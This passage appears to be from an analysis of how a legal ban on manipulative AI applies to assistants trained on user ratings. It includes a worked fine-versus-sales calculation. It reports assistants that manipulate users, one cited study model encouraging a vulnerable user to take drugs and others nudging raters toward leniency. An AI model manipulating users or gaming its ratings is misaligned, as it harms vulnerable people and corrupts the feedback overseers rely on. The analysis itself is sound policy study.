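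This prohibits certain uses and products, not ways of training. A company may still train an assistant on ratings that reward manipulation, as long as the resulting system doesn't break the law. But the ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that isn't their objective, so a company couldn't defend a system that manipulates people just by showing that the score used to train it left out their opinions.

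The ban requires significant harm, so it leaves out much of what the exclusions in this field are meant to prevent. It might well cover an assistant that encourages a vulnerable user to take drugs, like the model that Williams and colleagues trained, but it probably wouldn't cover one that makes millions of users slightly more lenient when they rate its work. Gradual changes are also hard to prove, because investigators would have to know what each person would have decided without the assistant.

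The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). In the two-developer game, a developer wins 8 points in sales by dropping the exclusion, and 7% of that is 0.56 points, less than the 1 point it gains overall. So the fine wouldn't change its decision even if it were certain. National authorities can also order a company to withdraw a prohibited system from the market, and in the game the developer would then lose all 8 points. That threat is enough to make it keep the exclusion if the chance of being caught is more than one in eight.
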